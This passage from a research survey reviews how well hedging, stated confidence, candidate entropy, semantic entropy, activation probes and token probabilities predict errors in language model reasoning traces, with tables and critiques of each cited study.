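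| Text examined | Right overall | Share with no hedge | Right with no hedge | Right with a hedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning traces (Pandey and colleagues) | about 80% | 25% | 96% | about 75% |
| Factual answers (Sadi and colleagues) | 56% | 83% | 60% | 36% |
| Qwen's claims (*Don't Pick a Winner*) | 62% | 67% | 59% | 36% |
| Llama's claims (*Don't Pick a Winner*) | 60% | 29% | 61% | 44% |

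The absence of hedges in a reasoning trace was a useful sign that the answer was right. Traces without hedges led to wrong answers 4% of the time, compared with about 20% for all traces. A hedge was a poor warning of an error, because hedges appeared in about 95% of the traces that led to wrong answers but also in about 70% of those that led to right answers. The number of hedges relative to checking phrases was more informative, with an AUROC of 0.698 among traces with at least one hedge.

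In the factual answers the pattern was nearly the opposite. In the study by Sadi and colleagues, 64% of hedged answers were wrong, compared with 44% of all answers, so a hedge was worth heeding. But only a quarter of the wrong answers were hedged, and the absence of a hedge offered almost no reassurance, since 40% of unhedged answers were wrong. In *Don't Pick a Winner*, a statement of confidence was better evidence that a claim was right than no statement either way. Claims that included words such as "I am confident" were right 80% of the time for Qwen and 71% for Llama. The last three columns of the table leave these claims out.

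These studies differ in both the task and the kind of text, so comparing them can't show which difference is responsible. Models may hedge less about facts than about reasoning problems, or they may express doubts in the reasoning trace but leave them out of the answer. Testing this would require counting hedges in reasoning traces on single-fact questions, which none of these studies did.

The closest evidence comes from *Can You Trust What I Think?* (Xu, 2026), in which models distilled from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 wrote biographies after producing a reasoning trace. A judge model removed sentences that only planned the text and labelled the rest as speculation, low certainty or high certainty. Xu then split the traces and biographies into single facts and checked them against Wikipedia. Facts stated with high certainty were more often correct, but only in models with at least eight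 billion parameters. Models included facts they had stated with doubt in the biography only slightly less often than facts they had stated confidently.

These findings are preliminary and reported without figures, so they don't show how strong the relation is. They do suggest some caution about giving the trace to a model as evidence. When Xu asked a model to check its own facts, it was more easily misled if given the whole trace than if given the fact alone. But a small separate classifier did best when given each fact with the matching sentences from the trace.

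Hedges can also mark the weaker statements in a trace without showing how reliable the whole trace is. *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026) compared a medical model before and after training on reasoning written by another model. In both cases, a hedged step was about 24 percentage points more likely than an unhedged one to contain an error. Errors in the traces became more common after training, but the overall hedging score barely changed, from 0.40 to 0.42. A threshold on that score chosen before training would therefore have let more errors through afterwards.

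### Separating the trace from the answer

A detector that reads the full response may rely mainly on the final answer. Zollicoffer, Vu and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection*. In the FORCE test, they replaced the final answer in every response with the correct one and left the reasoning unchanged. In the REMOVE test, they deleted the steps that stated the answer. Each response kept its original label of right or wrong. A detector that relies on the reasoning should still work in both tests.

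Several detectors did poorly under FORCE. RACE, which combines the consistency of reasoning paths with agreement among answers, had an AUROC of 0.243 under FORCE and 0.590 under REMOVE for Gemma 3 27B on GPQA-Diamond. Because 0.243 is far below 0.5, RACE usually gave wrong responses lower warning scores than right ones under FORCE. A detector that counts identical answers fell to exactly 0.5 under FORCE in every case because all the answers were the same.

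Zollicoffer and colleagues also built a detector, TRACT, from 11 simple features of the reasoning text. One is hedge slope, which measures whether hedges become more frequent through the trace. Others include the number of question marks, changes in step length, and how much vocabulary ten traces for the same question share. Across five models and four reasoning benchmarks, TRACT's AUROC averaged 0.67 under FORCE and 0.68 under REMOVE, though it ranged from 0.45 to 0.84 under both.

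The text retains a moderate signal without the announced answer, but it's unclear how much of that signal comes from hedging. On MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, a group of features based mainly on shared vocabulary reached 0.803 on its own. TRACT also combines the ten traces into one score per question, so much of its success could come from recognising hard questions. Deleting the final announcement doesn't remove candidate answers named earlier in the trace.

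### Asking for a confidence number

A number avoids the problem of interpreting words, but it raises two separate issues. One is whether wrong answers get lower numbers than right ones, which AUROC measures. The other is *calibration*, whether answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. The usual measure sorts *n* answers into groups by stated confidence and calculates the expected calibration error,

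$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|,$$

where acc and conf are the accuracy and average confidence in group *B<sub>m</sub>*. A model that always states 60% and is right 60% of the time has a perfect ECE of 0, but its AUROC is 0.5, so its confidence is useless as a warning about any particular answer.

*Thinking Out Loud* (Zeng, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) compared ordinary models with related models trained to reason. The table gives the AUROC of stated confidence on AIME, a mathematics competition, and on two factual benchmarks, SimpleQA and FreshQA.

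| Model | Trained to reason? | AIME | SimpleQA | FreshQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | no | 0.695 | 0.615 | 0.732 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | yes | 0.813 | 0.611 | 0.769 |
| Skywork-32B | yes | 0.928 | 0.615 | 0.789 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | no | 0.798 | 0.695 | 0.740 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | yes | 0.942 | 0.705 | 0.767 |

Reasoning training made confidence much more informative in mathematics but had almost no effect on SimpleQA. One plausible explanation is that a model can check the steps of a calculation as it writes them, but has no similar way to check a date it remembers.

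The same training also removed most refusals, which are a more obvious warning. Across the two factual benchmarks, Qwen2.5-32B declined to answer 2,492 questions, while R1-Distill-Qwen-32B declined only 76. The distilled model's accuracy on SimpleQA was 7.3%, compared with 5.3% for Qwen2.5-32B, so it must have answered most of the newly attempted questions incorrectly.

Longer reasoning can make a model's stated confidence less reliable. In *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested four reasoning models and found that they often stated more than 85% confidence in wrong answers. The researchers could vary the reasoning effort of two models, and for these, more effort raised accuracy on SimpleQA slightly but raised calibration error much more. Across all the benchmarks, on questions that OpenAI's o3-mini got wrong at every level of effort, its calibration error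 rose by seven percentage points from the lowest level to the highest. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the rise was two points.

Mei and colleagues then gave each trace to a fresh copy of the model and asked it to look for flaws. This improved calibration for o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 but worsened it for Claude.

Newer work finds that stated confidence has improved somewhat but is still unreliable. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that stated confidence tracked accuracy more closely in reasoning models than in others. However, overconfidence grew as questions got harder on a test with four levels of difficulty. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* used SimpleQA's own confidence prompt and found that models from several families consistently stated high confidence in wrong answers. Their scores were near zero mainly when they had already said they didn't know, so the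 scores added little information.

A model's stated confidence may also reflect its decision to answer more than the evidence that the answer is right. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) cites a finding by Kumaran that stated confidence predicts whether a model will submit an answer far better than it predicts whether the answer is right. The paper also found that a simple classifier applied to the model's activations was much better calibrated than the model's stated confidence. Training Qwen3-14B to state the classifier's estimate cut its calibration error on unfamiliar factual datasets from 0.542 to 0.113.

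### Rewarding calibrated confidence

Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards only correctness, so a lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer, and the model loses nothing by being confidently wrong. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, changed the reward to

$$R = C - (q - C)^2,$$

where *C* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *q* is the stated confidence. They call this reinforcement learning with calibration rewards, or RLCR. A wrong answer given with 90% confidence earns −0.81, but with 10% confidence it costs only 0.01.

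The reward might seem to encourage deliberately wrong answers with zero confidence. It doesn't, as a short calculation shows. If an answer has probability *p* of being right, its expected reward is

$$p - \bigl[p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2\bigr] = p^2 - (q-p)^2.$$

The best confidence to state is therefore *q* = *p*. The expected reward is then *p*², which is highest for the answer most likely to be right. Some calibration penalties lack this property. With a logarithmic penalty, a model would get a higher expected reward by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating zero confidence than by giving an answer with a 30% chance of being right and stating 30% confidence.

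Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on a version of HotpotQA that supplied paragraphs with each question but sometimes left out the relevant ones. RLCR was nearly as accurate as ordinary reinforcement learning (62.1% against 63.0%), with a lower calibration error (0.03 against 0.37) and a higher AUROC for its stated confidence (0.69 against 0.50). On six other benchmarks, its calibration error averaged 0.21 against 0.46, and its AUROC averaged 0.68 against 0.50. Those benchmarks include mathematics and common-sense questions as well as SimpleQA and TriviaQA, so the averages don't show how well RLCR works for recall.

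The reward for accurate confidence accounted for most of the improvement in calibration on HotpotQA. When the researchers told the RLCR model to skip its written analysis of uncertainty, its calibration error rose only from 0.03 to 0.09. Adding such an analysis to the ordinarily trained model reduced its error only from 0.37 to 0.34. A model can thus learn to state its confidence more accurately without writing much about its uncertainty, and writing about it helps little if training hasn't rewarded accurate confidence.

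RLCR still does not provide an early warning, because the model states its confidence only after its answer. On HotpotQA, this stated confidence also separated correct from incorrect answers slightly less well (AUROC 0.69) than the average probability of the answer's tokens in the ordinarily trained model (0.72), although those probabilities were badly calibrated.

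## Repeated and competing candidates

A reasoning trace can show doubt without hedging words, as in "1932. No, that was the tunnel. 1934." Another way to look for warnings of failed recall is therefore to record which candidate answers appear in the trace, how often and in what order, regardless of the wording around them.

Three patterns are easy to confuse. A model may name the same candidate each time it checks. It may drop one candidate for another and then go back. Or it may list several options before choosing, which can be an orderly way to search and may help, since recalling related facts can make the right answer easier to retrieve.

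For example, three traces about the opening of a bridge might each mention a date ten times and end on 1932.

| Pattern | Order of the ten mentions | Entropy | Switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returning to one candidate | 1932 every time | 0 | 0 |
| Listing, then choosing | 1931 twice, 1934 three times, 1932 five times | 1.03 | 2 |
| Switching | 1934, 1932, 1931, 1932, 1934, 1932, 1931, 1932, 1934, 1932 | 1.03 | 9 |

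Candidate entropy measures how evenly a trace divides its mentions among the candidates. If candidate *i* has a share *p<sub>i</sub>* of the mentions, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i.$$

For shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the three terms are 0.347, 0.361 and 0.322, which add up to about 1.03 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). The maximum for three candidates is ln 3, or about 1.10 nats.

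Entropy doesn't depend on the order of the candidates, so the trace that lists options and the trace that switches between them get the same score. It can even rank such traces in the wrong order. A trace that names each of the three dates once and then answers scores 1.10, more than the trace that switches. The trace in which Gemini 2.5 Flash listed ten kings of Nepal would score about 2.30 if every king counted as a candidate, yet it led to the right answer.

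A score of zero is ambiguous too. A model may name the same date ten times because it has recalled the right one or because it strongly favours a wrong one. Calderon and colleagues give a hypothetical example about where the band Oasis played their first show. Without reasoning, a model might give the same wrong answer in all eight attempts. With reasoning, it might give several different answers and be right twice. Both the entropy across attempts and the accuracy would then rise from zero.

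Mentions of an answer within one reasoning trace are not independent, because a model tends to repeat an answer it has already written. Ten mentions in one trace are therefore weaker evidence than ten separate attempts that give the same answer.

### Semantic entropy

Semantic entropy, which Pandey and colleagues compared with SelfDoubt, applies the same formula to separate attempts. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) sampled ten answers from a model and grouped two together if each implied the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as one answer.

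Semantic entropy is designed to detect "confabulations", wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, when asked about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model might give the right answer, KRAS G12C, on one attempt and KRAS G12D on the next. Averaged over 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy calculated without grouping answers by meaning.

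Answers can be grouped wrongly, and counting candidates in a trace would have the same problem. Farquhar and colleagues asked Llama 2 when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Some answers gave only the year, 1998, and others gave 1 October 1998. The method put these in separate groups and so flagged a right answer as a likely confabulation.

Semantic entropy also misses errors that a model makes every time. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun et al., 2025) separated wrong answers that a model repeated in all 15 extra samples from those that varied. On TriviaQA, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.91–0.92 for the varying errors in four models, but only 0.44–0.52 for the repeated ones. The low scores are almost inevitable, because repeated errors are defined by agreement, and answers that all agree have an entropy of zero. A more informative result is that varying errors became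 rarer in larger models, while repeated errors did not. If that trend holds, a larger share of the remaining errors will be repeated ones as models grow, which makes agreement less reassuring.

Models seldom share such errors. Of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B repeated an error, Llama 3.1 70B repeated the same error on only 9.6%. Comparing answers with a second model may therefore reveal a repeated error that more samples from the first would not.

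The candidate answers within a reasoning trace could in principle help distinguish good attempts at a question from bad ones, which semantic entropy cannot do. Using them would also avoid the ten samples that semantic entropy requires.

### Does confidence summarise the alternatives?

Podolak and Verma (2025), in *Read Your Own Mind*, asked whether one long trace could replace several samples. They gave 270 questions to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, an open model that learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's outputs. The questions came from TriviaQA, SimpleQA, the general-knowledge benchmark MMLU and two mathematics problem sets. They removed the answer options from the MMLU questions and labelled each question by hand as fact retrieval, mathematical reasoning or another skill.

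The model gave an answer and then its confidence as a percentage. To control the length of the reasoning, the researchers cut the trace off at a fixed number of tokens. If the model tried to stop sooner, they added "Wait," and made it continue. For comparison, they calculated semantic entropy from ten short answers without reasoning, which together took about as many tokens as one 220-token trace.

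| Questions | Signal | Tokens | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact retrieval | Stated confidence, no reasoning | 16 | 0.51 | 0.66 |
| Fact retrieval | Stated confidence after reasoning | 223 | 0.53 | 0.84 |
| Fact retrieval | Semantic entropy | 177 | 0.47 | 0.89 |
| Mathematics | Stated confidence, no reasoning | 15 | 0.27 | 0.59 |
| Mathematics | Stated confidence after reasoning | 222 | 0.56 | 0.73 |
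| Mathematics | Semantic entropy | 241 | 0.25 | 0.86 |

On fact retrieval, reasoning made the model's confidence much more informative but barely changed its accuracy.

The researchers then tested whether a second model could reconstruct this confidence from the trace alone. GPT-4o-mini listed every candidate in the trace, then predicted which one DeepSeek would give as its final answer. The researchers calculated the entropy of GPT-4o-mini's predicted probabilities. Over all 270 questions, with traces of about 3,400 tokens, this entropy predicted DeepSeek's errors with an AUROC of 0.841, compared with 0.851 for DeepSeek's own confidence.

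Podolak and Verma concluded that the model has no hidden confidence it can simply read out. In their view, it has to explore possible answers in writing first, and the percentage it then states mostly summarises the alternatives in the trace. This would explain why its stated confidence is nearly useless without reasoning, why reasoning makes it more informative even when accuracy doesn't improve, and why a reader can recover it from the trace.

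The data support a weaker conclusion, because stated confidence on fact retrieval already had an above-chance AUROC of 0.66 without reasoning. A low score also shows only that the model didn't express a useful estimate. Classifiers that read internal activations have found information about upcoming errors that models do not state.

The reader test is also flawed, because the instructions told DeepSeek to keep re-evaluating its confidence as it reasoned. Its trace therefore contained explicit statements of confidence as well as alternative answers. When asked where the Fitzwilliam Museum is, DeepSeek considered London and Oxford before settling on Cambridge, but it also wrote that its confidence was high, and GPT-4o-mini could have relied on that remark alone.

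The other flaw is in the list of candidates. The researchers told GPT-4o-mini to add the correct answer to the list if the trace did not contain it. If the right date was 1932 and DeepSeek named only 1934, the reader chose among 1932, 1934 and "unknown". If DeepSeek named only 1932, the reader chose between 1932 and "unknown". Wrong answers therefore tended to produce longer lists, which can raise the entropy whatever the trace contains. The length of the list cannot explain the whole result, because the reader's predictions improved as it saw more of the trace.

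Two scores can have similar AUROCs without containing the same information. The rank correlation between the reader's entropy and DeepSeek's confidence was 0.57, so they often disagreed about which answers were doubtful.

Question difficulty may account for part of the 0.84, because the fact-retrieval set mixed easy trivia with much harder SimpleQA questions. The same model's stated confidence scored only 0.611 on SimpleQA alone in the study by Zeng and colleagues, and 0.782 on TriviaQA alone in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025). The prompts differed, but neither result suggests that the score would stay at 0.84 within one benchmark, let alone within one question.

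### Alternatives in the trace and alternatives in the model

Yoon and colleagues provide better evidence that alternatives affect confidence. They stopped the DeepSeek model at successive points in a trace and asked for its answer and its confidence. On a question about the Athenian reformer Cleisthenes, the answer was right at every point. Confidence rose when the model recalled a supporting fact, fell when it considered Pericles, and rose again when it rejected him. This single example shows that a rival candidate can lower a model's confidence without changing its answer.

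In a broader test, removing behaviours such as exploring alternatives and backtracking from the traces made calibration significantly worse. Prompting models to reason explicitly about their confidence helped only a little, so Podolak and Verma's instructions alone are less likely to explain their result.

The alternatives in a reasoning trace may not match the answers the model would give if asked repeatedly. Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Self-reflective Uncertainties*, using TriviaQA, Natural Questions and SimpleQA. They asked each model to summarize every answer it considered possible, then compared the summary with 50 sampled answers. A judge model predicted a missing word in a new answer, once after reading the summary and once after reading the samples. The summary scored worse the more these two predictions differed.

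For the DeepSeek model that Podolak and Verma used, the average difference was 0.108 for a summary written after reasoning and 0.096 when the model's plain answer served as the summary. Summaries based on 20 actual samples did best, at 0.090.

Qwen2.5-72B often listed too many options. For 36% of questions, it named several possible answers in its summary even though all its samples gave the same one. The prompt had asked for alternatives, so the model may have added some only to comply. The extra options were still somewhat useful. On Natural Questions, summaries written after step-by-step reasoning included the true answer 74.1% of the time, compared with 71.3% for plain answers.

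These results weaken the idea that a reasoning trace works like a set of samples. A model can name a rival date because that date is a real competitor to its answer, or because careful-looking traces usually consider an alternative. Counting candidates would not distinguish the two cases.

### Many proposals of the same answer

In mathematics and science, most reasoning traces return to the same answer instead of switching to another. *On the Interplay Between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues, 2026) examined 9,424 traces from three open 32-billion-parameter models on five benchmarks, of which three were mathematics and two were multiple-choice tests of science and general knowledge.

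The researchers counted *answer proposals*, sentences in which the model arrives at an answer and could plausibly stop. In about 87% of the traces, the model proposed only one distinct answer. Traces averaged about eight proposals overall. Those with a single answer averaged between 4.7 and 8.6 proposals, depending on the model, and those with two answers averaged between 11 and 17.

Repeating an answer was not a clear sign of difficulty. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, the models were right about 95% of the time, yet traces that proposed only one answer proposed it six to nine times. On GPQA-Diamond, where the models were right 60–67% of the time, such traces proposed their answer three to seven times on average.

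Repetitions are also likely to come too late to serve as an early warning and redirect the model. If a trace proposes only one answer, the model has probably committed to it by the first proposal.

To find out what makes a model stop or reconsider, Cheng and colleagues looked for a *confidence direction* in its activations. After each proposal they added an unfinished sentence about the model's confidence on a scale from 0 to 9, and calculated the expected number from the probabilities of the digits. They then split the proposals at the median, took 100 from the high-confidence group *M*<sup>+</sup> and 100 from the low-confidence group *M*<sup>−</sup>, and subtracted one average from the other:

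$$v = \frac{1}{100}\sum_{p \in M^+} h(p) - \frac{1}{100}\sum_{q \in M^-} h(q).$$

Here *h* is the list of activations at the end of the added sentence. Researchers can add the resulting list of numbers, *v*, to the model's activations to raise its stated confidence, or subtract *v* to lower it.

The same direction also changed backtracking. Adding it at a proposal lowered the probability of a word such as "Wait" or "But" coming next by 22 to 34 percentage points, and subtracting it raised that probability by 36 to 42 points. When the researchers kept adding it after a proposal in the middle of a trace, the model made about four fewer further proposals and wrote 1,323 fewer tokens on average, with little loss of accuracy. Subtracting it had the opposite effect.

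This is good evidence that something related to stated confidence can control whether a model reconsiders. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't show that models ordinarily use this direction to decide whether to reconsider. In some traces, the model finally chose an answer because it had already spent so long on the problem, which suggests that a model can also stop without high confidence.

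More backtracking did little to correct errors. The researchers selected wrong proposals on questions for which the model had also proposed the right answer, either elsewhere in the trace or in another attempt. When the model continued normally from these proposals, it reached the right answer only 16–17% of the time. Subtracting the confidence direction raised this to 18–19%. But subtracting it after right proposals also raised the share that ended in a wrong answer, from 7–12% to 9–13%. Lower confidence seems to have made the model slightly less likely to keep its proposed answer, whether right or wrong.

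### The missing count for factual questions

Applying the 87% figure to factual recall would be a mistake. Cheng and colleagues excluded guesses such as "maybe it is X" from their definition of a proposal, because they wanted points at which the model could stop. In a trace about a date or a name, competing candidates are most likely to appear as guesses of this kind. In gpt-oss-20b's trace about the Mexican dam, for example, only one of the four countries named might have met the definition.

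A limited search found no study that directly counts candidates in reasoning traces on SimpleQA-type questions and relates the counts to errors. Podolak and Verma had GPT-4o-mini extract lists of candidates, but they reported only how well the entropy calculated from those lists predicted errors. Kirchhof and colleagues used SimpleQA, but studied summaries they had asked the models to write.

Such a count would have to record both the number and order of mentions, and control for question difficulty and trace length. Very short traces would also be a problem because they may contain only a few mentions, and with two mentions, candidate entropy can only be 0 or 0.69. On TriviaQA, gpt-oss-20b's traces averaged only about 100 tokens.

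### Repetitive checking and wrong answers

*The Tell-Tale Trace* (Sourav and Balwani, 2026) provides evidence from logic puzzles on whether repetition accompanies errors. The researchers gave five models Boolean satisfiability problems, which ask whether any assignment of true and false to a set of variables makes a formula true. They labelled each sentence of each reasoning trace by its function, such as assigning a value, checking a clause or backtracking.

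The researchers first compared wrong traces from Llama 3 8B with right traces from Qwen3-14B on the same problems. The wrong traces contained a larger share of checking sentences (61% against 49%) and repeated a recent pattern of steps more often. Their final answers also began earlier, 77% of the way through the trace instead of 90%. The researchers called this combination premature verification collapse.

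But the two models also write differently, so the comparison may partly reflect their styles. When the researchers compared right and wrong traces from the same model, the repetition effect disappeared. Wrong traces were slightly less repetitive than right ones in both Llama models and clearly less repetitive in OLMo2-13B. The only clear difference shared by all three models was that wrong traces contained more backtracking. In Llama 3 8B, backtracking made up 3.9% of sentences in wrong traces and 2.1% in right ones.

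Sourav and Balwani also built an early-warning score from these patterns. It flagged 80.2% of Llama 3 8B's wrong traces before the final answer, with a median lead of 23 sentences, but only 35.7% of Llama 3 70B's, with a median lead of zero. They did not report how many right traces the score flagged, so even the 80.2% rate is not enough to conclude that the warning would be useful.

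## Token probabilities and the moment of commitment

Counting hedges and candidates uses only the words of a trace. But a language model also assigns a probability to every possible next token before it writes one, and these probabilities might show doubt that doesn't appear in the wording. Whether they show it early enough depends on when the model commits to an answer.

A signal can appear well before the answer and still be too late, because the model has already committed. Zhang and colleagues distinguish commitment from *answer onset*, the first token at which the text reveals the answer, and call the number of tokens between them the *lead*. Suppose a model commits at token 40 of its trace and first states its answer at token 200. A burst of uncertainty at token 120 would come 80 tokens after the model committed, even though the answer wouldn't appear for another 80 tokens.

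### Three ways to locate commitment

The most common method is forced answering, which Datta and colleagues used. Researchers cut the reasoning trace off after each sentence and make the model answer from that point. In a second method, resampling, they let the model continue from the cut many times and record the answer each continuation reaches. They can also train a probe, a small classifier, to predict the final answer from the model's internal activations.

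These methods can disagree. A model forced to answer early in a trace about a bridge might say 1934, yet 60 of 100 continuations from the same point might end on 1932. The forced answer would then be only a provisional guess. Resampling comes closest to testing whether a warning could still change the outcome, but it takes a lot of computation. Sampling 100 continuations from each of 50 sentences means generating 5,000 continuations for a single trace.

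Forced answers can also be correct early on but change later. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* found that models could often answer arithmetic problems correctly right after reading the question, but became less able to partway through the trace. They usually settled on the right answer only near the end.

### How early models settle

Datta and colleagues applied forced answering to four kinds of task. Forced answers often change for a sentence or two and then change back, so the researchers also smoothed each sequence by counting a change only if the new answer lasted for several sentences. The table gives their results for Qwen3-4B, a small open model.

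| Task | Answer never changed | Never changed, after smoothing | Tokens after last change, after smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 58.6% | 67.0% | 867 |
| Mathematics with a numeric answer | 19.4% | 23.5% | 1,193 |
| Writing a search query | 53.5% | 63.0% | 107 |
| Choosing a software tool | 97.7% | 98.8% | 856 |

Overall, the model changed its answer on only 32% of questions and wrote an average of about 760 tokens after the last change. Both figures depend heavily on the mix of tasks. The model almost never changed its choice of tool, but it changed its answer on about four in five mathematics problems. None of the four tasks consists of recalling a single fact from memory.

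The main results don't separate right answers from wrong ones, but one of the harder benchmarks allows a rough estimate of how many errors were fixed before the reasoning began. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, the model was right only 5.2% of the time, yet its forced answer never changed on 39.2% of questions. Even if every right answer was among the unchanged ones, more than a third of the wrong answers must have been in place from the start, so nothing in the trace could have revealed those errors before the model committed to them.

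When answers change, they tend to change abruptly. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* tracked models' confidence in their forced answers on mathematics, logic and science problems. In gpt-oss-20b's solutions to competition mathematics, the largest rise in confidence from a single sentence was typically 4.6 times the second largest. The largest rise came 43–68% of the way through gpt-oss-20b's traces, depending on the dataset, but only 13–23% of the way through a Gemma 4 model's.

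The researchers checked the boundary by altering numbers in gpt-oss-20b's traces. The model kept its answer in 61% of runs when they changed a fifth of the numbers before the jump, and in 95% when they changed a fifth of the numbers after it. The study excluded problems that the model could solve without reasoning, so it omits many of the earliest commitments.

Hedging was still common after the jump, when it had little effect on the answer, so many of the hedges that SelfDoubt counts probably come too late to be an early warning.

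### Answers readable before they are written

*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to studying factual recall. It tests DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b on two multiple-choice benchmarks. MMLU-Redux is a corrected set of general-knowledge questions that mostly require recall, and GPQA-Diamond contains harder science questions.

The researchers tried to predict the model's final choice from partial traces using forced answering, a probe, and a text monitor. The monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the partial trace and named the option the model seemed to favour, or none. The probe combined activations from all the tokens so far. For DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU-Redux, it identified the final choice 88% of the time on average, while a probe that used one token at a time was right 32% of the time, not far above chance.

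On MMLU-Redux, the probe and forced answering were accurate almost from the start, and the monitor caught up later. On GPQA-Diamond, all three were much less accurate at first and improved together. Boppana and colleagues compared how fast the accuracy of the probe and the monitor rose through the trace. For DeepSeek-R1, the two rates differed by 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. The contrast between datasets was weaker for gpt-oss-120b, with differences of 0.435 and 0.227.

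For a question about the meaning of the term "New World Order", the probe gave DeepSeek-R1's eventual choice a probability of over 90% before the trace began. The model still wrote that it needed to recall the term, then went through all four options three times while the probe's prediction stayed the same.

The gap between the probe and the monitor may be somewhat exaggerated, because the monitor was instructed to name no option rather than guess too early. Models may also commit later on open-ended questions, where they have to produce a name instead of recognising it among the options. The probe predicts which option the model will choose, not whether that option is right. Even so, the results suggest that models often commit very early on recall questions, which leaves little of the trace in which a warning could be useful.

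Backtracking did reflect real uncertainty in DeepSeek-R1's MMLU-Redux traces. Backtracking, reconsideration and sudden realisations were less than half as frequent when the probe was at least 90% confident throughout (0.020 per step against 0.045). But whether they came before or after a shift in the probe's prediction varied by model and dataset, so they are not a dependable early sign.

A probe can also read information that the model doesn't use. To test for this, *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) removed the component of the activations corresponding to the answer. The removal changed whether the final answer was right in up to 23% of cases for one model on mathematics and up to 55% for another on a logic task, so the information affects the answer at least some of the time.

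### Uncertainty about the next token

Probes need access to a model's activations, but some companies that don't release their models still provide token probabilities. One common measure of uncertainty is the entropy of these probabilities, which has the same formula as candidate entropy. If *p*<sub>1</sub> is the probability of the likeliest next token and *p*<sub>2</sub> that of the second likeliest, two others are

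$$\text{margin} = p_1 - p_2, \qquad \text{negative log-probability} = -\ln p_1.$$

More uncertainty means higher entropy, a smaller margin and a higher negative log-probability. The table applies these three measures to a model about to write the year a bridge opened, treating each year as one token.

| Probabilities of 1932, 1934 and 1931 | Entropy | Margin | Negative log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
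| 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.39 | 0.85 | 0.11 |
| 0.50, 0.49, 0.01 | 0.74 | 0.01 | 0.69 |
| 0.40, 0.35, 0.25 | 1.08 | 0.05 | 0.92 |

The measures don't always agree. The margin is smallest in the second row, where two years are almost tied, but entropy is highest in the third, where all three are plausible. All three measures also respond to uncertainty about wording. For example, the probability may be split between "The" and "It" at the start of a sentence even when only one year is likely.

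### Committed failure and persistent uncertainty

*How Language Models Fail* (Thoria, Jafari and colleagues, 2026) used these measures to study how much of a trace is needed to predict an error. The paper proposed that reasoning fails in two ways. In *committed failure*, the model takes a wrong path early, so the beginning of the trace predicts the error better than the whole trace does, because later tokens only add noise. In *persistent uncertainty*, the model never settles on a path, and prediction keeps improving until the end of the trace.

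They tested nine models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on mathematics, science and code. Each model answered each question once. At every token, the researchers calculated the three measures, the number of tokens needed to cover 90% of the probability, and the share of tokens nearly tied for first place. They took the mean and maximum of all five measures over the first 128, 256, 400, 512, 1,024 and 2,048 tokens, and over the full trace. For each window, a simple classifier used these ten numbers to predict whether the final answer was wrong.

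They scored the predictions with *PR-AUC*, the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged traces that really failed, and recall is the share of failures that the classifier flagged. If 20 of 100 traces fail and a classifier flags 25 traces, including 15 of the failures, its precision is 60% and its recall is 75%. PR-AUC summarises precision across all levels of recall. Random guessing gets a PR-AUC of about the failure rate, 0.20 in this example, while its AUROC would be 0.5. The researchers preferred PR-AUC because, when failures are rare, AUROC can be high even if most warnings are false alarms.

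Wrong traces are often longer than correct ones, so a measure taken over the full trace may partly reflect length. To reduce this problem, the researchers deleted everything after the marker that introduces the final answer. However, the model may commit to an answer much earlier than that marker, so the remaining trace may still include text written after commitment.

Two cases show the expected patterns clearly. For Gemma 4 31B on coding problems, PR-AUC fell from 0.430 with the first 256 tokens to 0.374 with the full trace. For Llama 3.1 8B on competition mathematics, it rose from 0.762 with 128 tokens to 0.821 with the full trace.

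Thoria and colleagues classified 14 combinations of model and dataset as committed failure and nine as persistent uncertainty. The difference between the best early window and the full trace had the predicted sign in 20 of the 23 combinations, including all 14 in the first group and six in the second. In the other three, the difference was within about 0.003 of zero. The 23 include one combination that the researchers split by difficulty level, and without that split the count was 17 of 20.

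The 20 of 23 result is weaker evidence than it seems. The researchers classified a combination as committed failure only if an early window beat the full trace, so all 14 combinations in that class had the predicted sign by definition. They also compared the full trace with the best of several early windows, which will often come out slightly ahead by chance. In most of the 14, the 95% confidence interval for the difference included zero, and the pooled difference was only 0.013.

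The study's "commitment point" is the window that best predicts errors across a whole dataset, which differs from commitment as this report defines it. The researchers did not check whether individual answers had stopped changing by then. With only one trace per question, they couldn't rule out question difficulty as the reason early tokens predict errors.

### Why sampling can miss a committed failure

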